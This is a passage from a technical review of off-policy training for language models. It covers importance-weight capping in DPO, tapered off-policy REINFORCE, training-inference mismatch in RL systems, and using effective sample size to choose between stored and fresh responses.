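Lowering the sampling temperature raises the measured consistency without making the data a more faithful sample of what the policy writes. The policy sampled its continuations at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for its own responses. Temperature doesn't explain the whole gain, since the method still scored 70.6 when continuations were sampled at 0.8. The combined data also benefited from a search over learning rates and opening lengths, whereas the on-policy runs used settings recommended in earlier work.

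When Gemma-2 rewrote the stronger model's whole response, the result had a high reward (0.151) but a consistency of only 0.68. Training on these rewritten responses with ordinary DPO gave a score of 68.4 on AlpacaEval 2, no better than training on the policy's own responses. Adding WPO's weights raised the score to 75.7, but raised the score for continued responses only from 71.9 to 73.1, as one would expect if the weights correct for a mismatch. On Llama-3, however, the weights lowered the score for continued responses from 50.6 to 37.4.

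For Mistral-7B, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, the stronger model's complete responses worked better than the policy's own. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found, that a weakly trained model may gain more from other models' data.

### Different weights for good and bad answers

A second intermediate method keeps the stored responses but treats good and bad ones differently. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, studied training on individual answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. REINFORCE is the basic reinforcement learning method that multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward. Applied to stored answers without weights, it maximizes

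$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum, over good answers, has an upper limit because no probability can exceed 1, but the second, over bad answers, can keep improving the objective without limit as their probabilities approach zero. Lowering a bad answer's probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-11}$ improves the objective as much as lowering it from 10% to 1%. Because the answer stays in the dataset, training keeps pushing its logit down at nearly full strength, which also damages the model's predictions on other text through the shared parameters. With fresh samples, the model would soon stop generating the answer, so training would no longer push it down.

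DPO's coefficient weakens this push as the two responses separate, though with a small $\beta$ it does so very slowly. Importance sampling also stops it, because the weight $\pi/\mu$ of a bad answer falls along with its probability. But the same weight slows learning from good answers that the policy rarely gives. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) therefore uses the weight, capped at 1, only for bad answers:

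| Method | Good answer, $\pi/\mu=0.01$ | Good answer, $\pi/\mu=50$ | Bad answer, $\pi/\mu=0.01$ | Bad answer, $\pi/\mu=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full weights | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weights capped at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper limit and would lose it if bad answers always kept some minimum weight. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own stored solutions to school mathematics problems. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed, and most of its output was malformed by the end. PPO soon stopped improving because it ignores answers whose ratio has moved too far from 1. DPO did better than both but clearly worse than TOPR.

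Capping every weight at 1 reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR but failed when good answers were scarce, because training lowered their probability along with everything else and their small weights then kept them from recovering. Full weights did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limit the length of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and made 60% of the answers bad, training with full weights raised the share of the model's solutions with faulty reasoning from 12% to 31%.

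They also found that the baseline matters off-policy, as it does in the three-response example. A negative baseline pulls the policy toward the data, and a baseline of −1 gives bad answers a total reward of zero, which effectively removes them from the dataset. Accuracy was highest when good answers made up 10–20% of the effective dataset.

TOPR's asymmetry fits the results of WPO and Gate-DPO, where weakening the push on rejected responses also seemed to matter most. But Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR only on data from an earlier version of the same model. If a different model generated the data, a bad answer could easily be billions of times less likely under the policy than under that model. Its weight would then be practically zero from the first step, and TOPR would reduce to supervised fine-tuning on the good answers.

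### Truncated weights in training for reasoning

Most recent evidence on capped weights comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the mismatch is usually small. Training systems generate text with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate software, and numerical differences give the same model slightly different token probabilities in each. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that a few tokens had a probability near 1 in one and near 0 in the other. They proposed *truncated importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's loss by its probability ratio, up to a cap, and several widely used training frameworks adopted it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, their workshop paper, reports that this method stabilized training even when the inference engine used very low numerical precision.

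*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested this against an engine built to reproduce the trainer's probabilities exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard engine's score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 late in training, while the exact engine's rose to 0.534. In a smaller model, capping token weights and also discarding whole responses with a large total mismatch performed nearly as well as the exact engine. Without such a reference, the thresholds for capping and discarding are still set largely by trial and error.

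Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that training collapsed earlier with capped weights than with uncapped ones. They suspect that the cap mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios are the noisiest, and so biases training against those tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a looser cap for unlikely tokens, which gave the best average on three models.

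Rare tokens had little to do with the training collapses. Qi and colleagues stabilized training with uncapped weights by blocking only the updates that lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a negative score. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and only tokens that started with a probability of at least 0.5 could lose that much.

Sequence weights become a problem when the data is older. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses up to 10 updates old. They weighted each response by its whole-sequence ratio, capped at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried. But the effective sample size still fell, then the policy moved abruptly and accuracy dropped. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also finds that truncation sometimes only postpones a collapse. Huang and colleagues got stable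 training with data up to 128 updates old by adding a baseline suited to weighted data and reducing the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so the learning rate halves if the effective share of a batch falls to a quarter of its on-policy value.

Some experiments suggest that the weights matter less than a limit on how far the policy can move. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of the ratio in GRPO, which multiplies the gradient by it and drops tokens whose ratio has already moved too far in the direction of the update. With two updates per batch, removing the multiplication had almost no effect on stability, but keeping the tokens that GRPO would have dropped made training unstable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches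 a similar conclusion about GRPO, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats mild bias as harmless compared with the variance of full weights.

Fresh samples did not guarantee stability either. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so GRPO never drops a token. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training this way eventually collapsed. Differences between engines may have contributed, since training on fresh samples stayed stable with the exact engine.

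### How much of this applies to preference pairs?

The finding that the weights can be left out applies least to off-policy preference learning. It comes from reasoning experiments in which nearly the same model generated the data and a separate rule limited each update. Much preference data comes from other models or people, and DPO has no such rule. However, DPO is less exposed to the bias that leaving out the weights causes.

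The thresholds don't transfer, because a cap of 8 on one response's ratio has no obvious equivalent for the product of two ratios, and a cap on token ratios doesn't limit that product. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes an intermediate weight, the product of the ratios up to the current token. It has lower variance than the whole-sequence ratio because it leaves out later tokens, whose ratios average 1. If every token has a mean squared ratio of 1.01, this reduces the mean squared weight of a 200-token response from 7.3 to an average of 3.2. But leaving out later tokens avoids bias only if the training signal at a token doesn't depend on them. In DPO it does, because the label and the coefficient both depend on the complete responses.

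The warning about effective sample size should apply even more strongly to pairs, since their weights vary more. The danger of pushing hard against negative examples should also apply to pairs. Qi and colleagues also tested their limit on policy movement with a learned reward model on UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH prompts, and the reward rose faster than with GRPO. That experiment used fresh responses, so it doesn't show how capped weights would perform on stored pairs.

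### Measurements that can guide the choice

Response length is a first guide to which is better. If the two models differ by about 10% on a typical token, as in the earlier examples, full weights are reasonable at 50 tokens, and normalized or capped weights may be enough at 200. At 1,000 tokens, fresh samples are usually the only practical way to represent the policy. For pairs of responses, these thresholds are about half as long.

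The effective sample size is more direct where $\mu$ is known. SWIFT's *training inference mismatch* documentation describes how to log it during training, along with the fraction of weights that reached the cap. In the three-response example, 100 stored responses are equivalent to about 2.8 fresh ones. The effective sample size needs to be read together with the mean weight, because a dataset that lacks the good response has a computed effective sample size of about 50, which looks healthy, but a mean weight of 0.4 instead of 1. A low effective sample size with a mean near 1 favours normalizing or capping the weights, while a mean far below 1 means new responses are needed.

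The cost of labels can reverse this advice. In the example, 100 fresh responses with accurate labels are as informative as about 2,200 stored ones with normalized weights. Sampling is the natural choice if a program can check answers, because fresh labels then cost almost nothing. But if only a specialist can judge them, 2,200 existing labels may be cheaper than 100 new ones. The amount of computation also depends on how fresh the responses must be. Huang and colleagues trained on slightly older responses and matched or nearly matched the accuracy of fully on-policy training with 31–60% fewer GPU hours, mostly because the hardware no longer had to wait for the longest responses to finish.

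Judge error limits how much fresh samples can help. One can estimate this error by having people label a few hundred of the policy's own responses and comparing their choices with the judge's. Errors unrelated to any feature of the response mostly add noise, which more samples reduce. More samples don't correct a consistent preference for length or style, so such a bias is a reason to keep human-labelled pairs in the training data, even if they add some variance.
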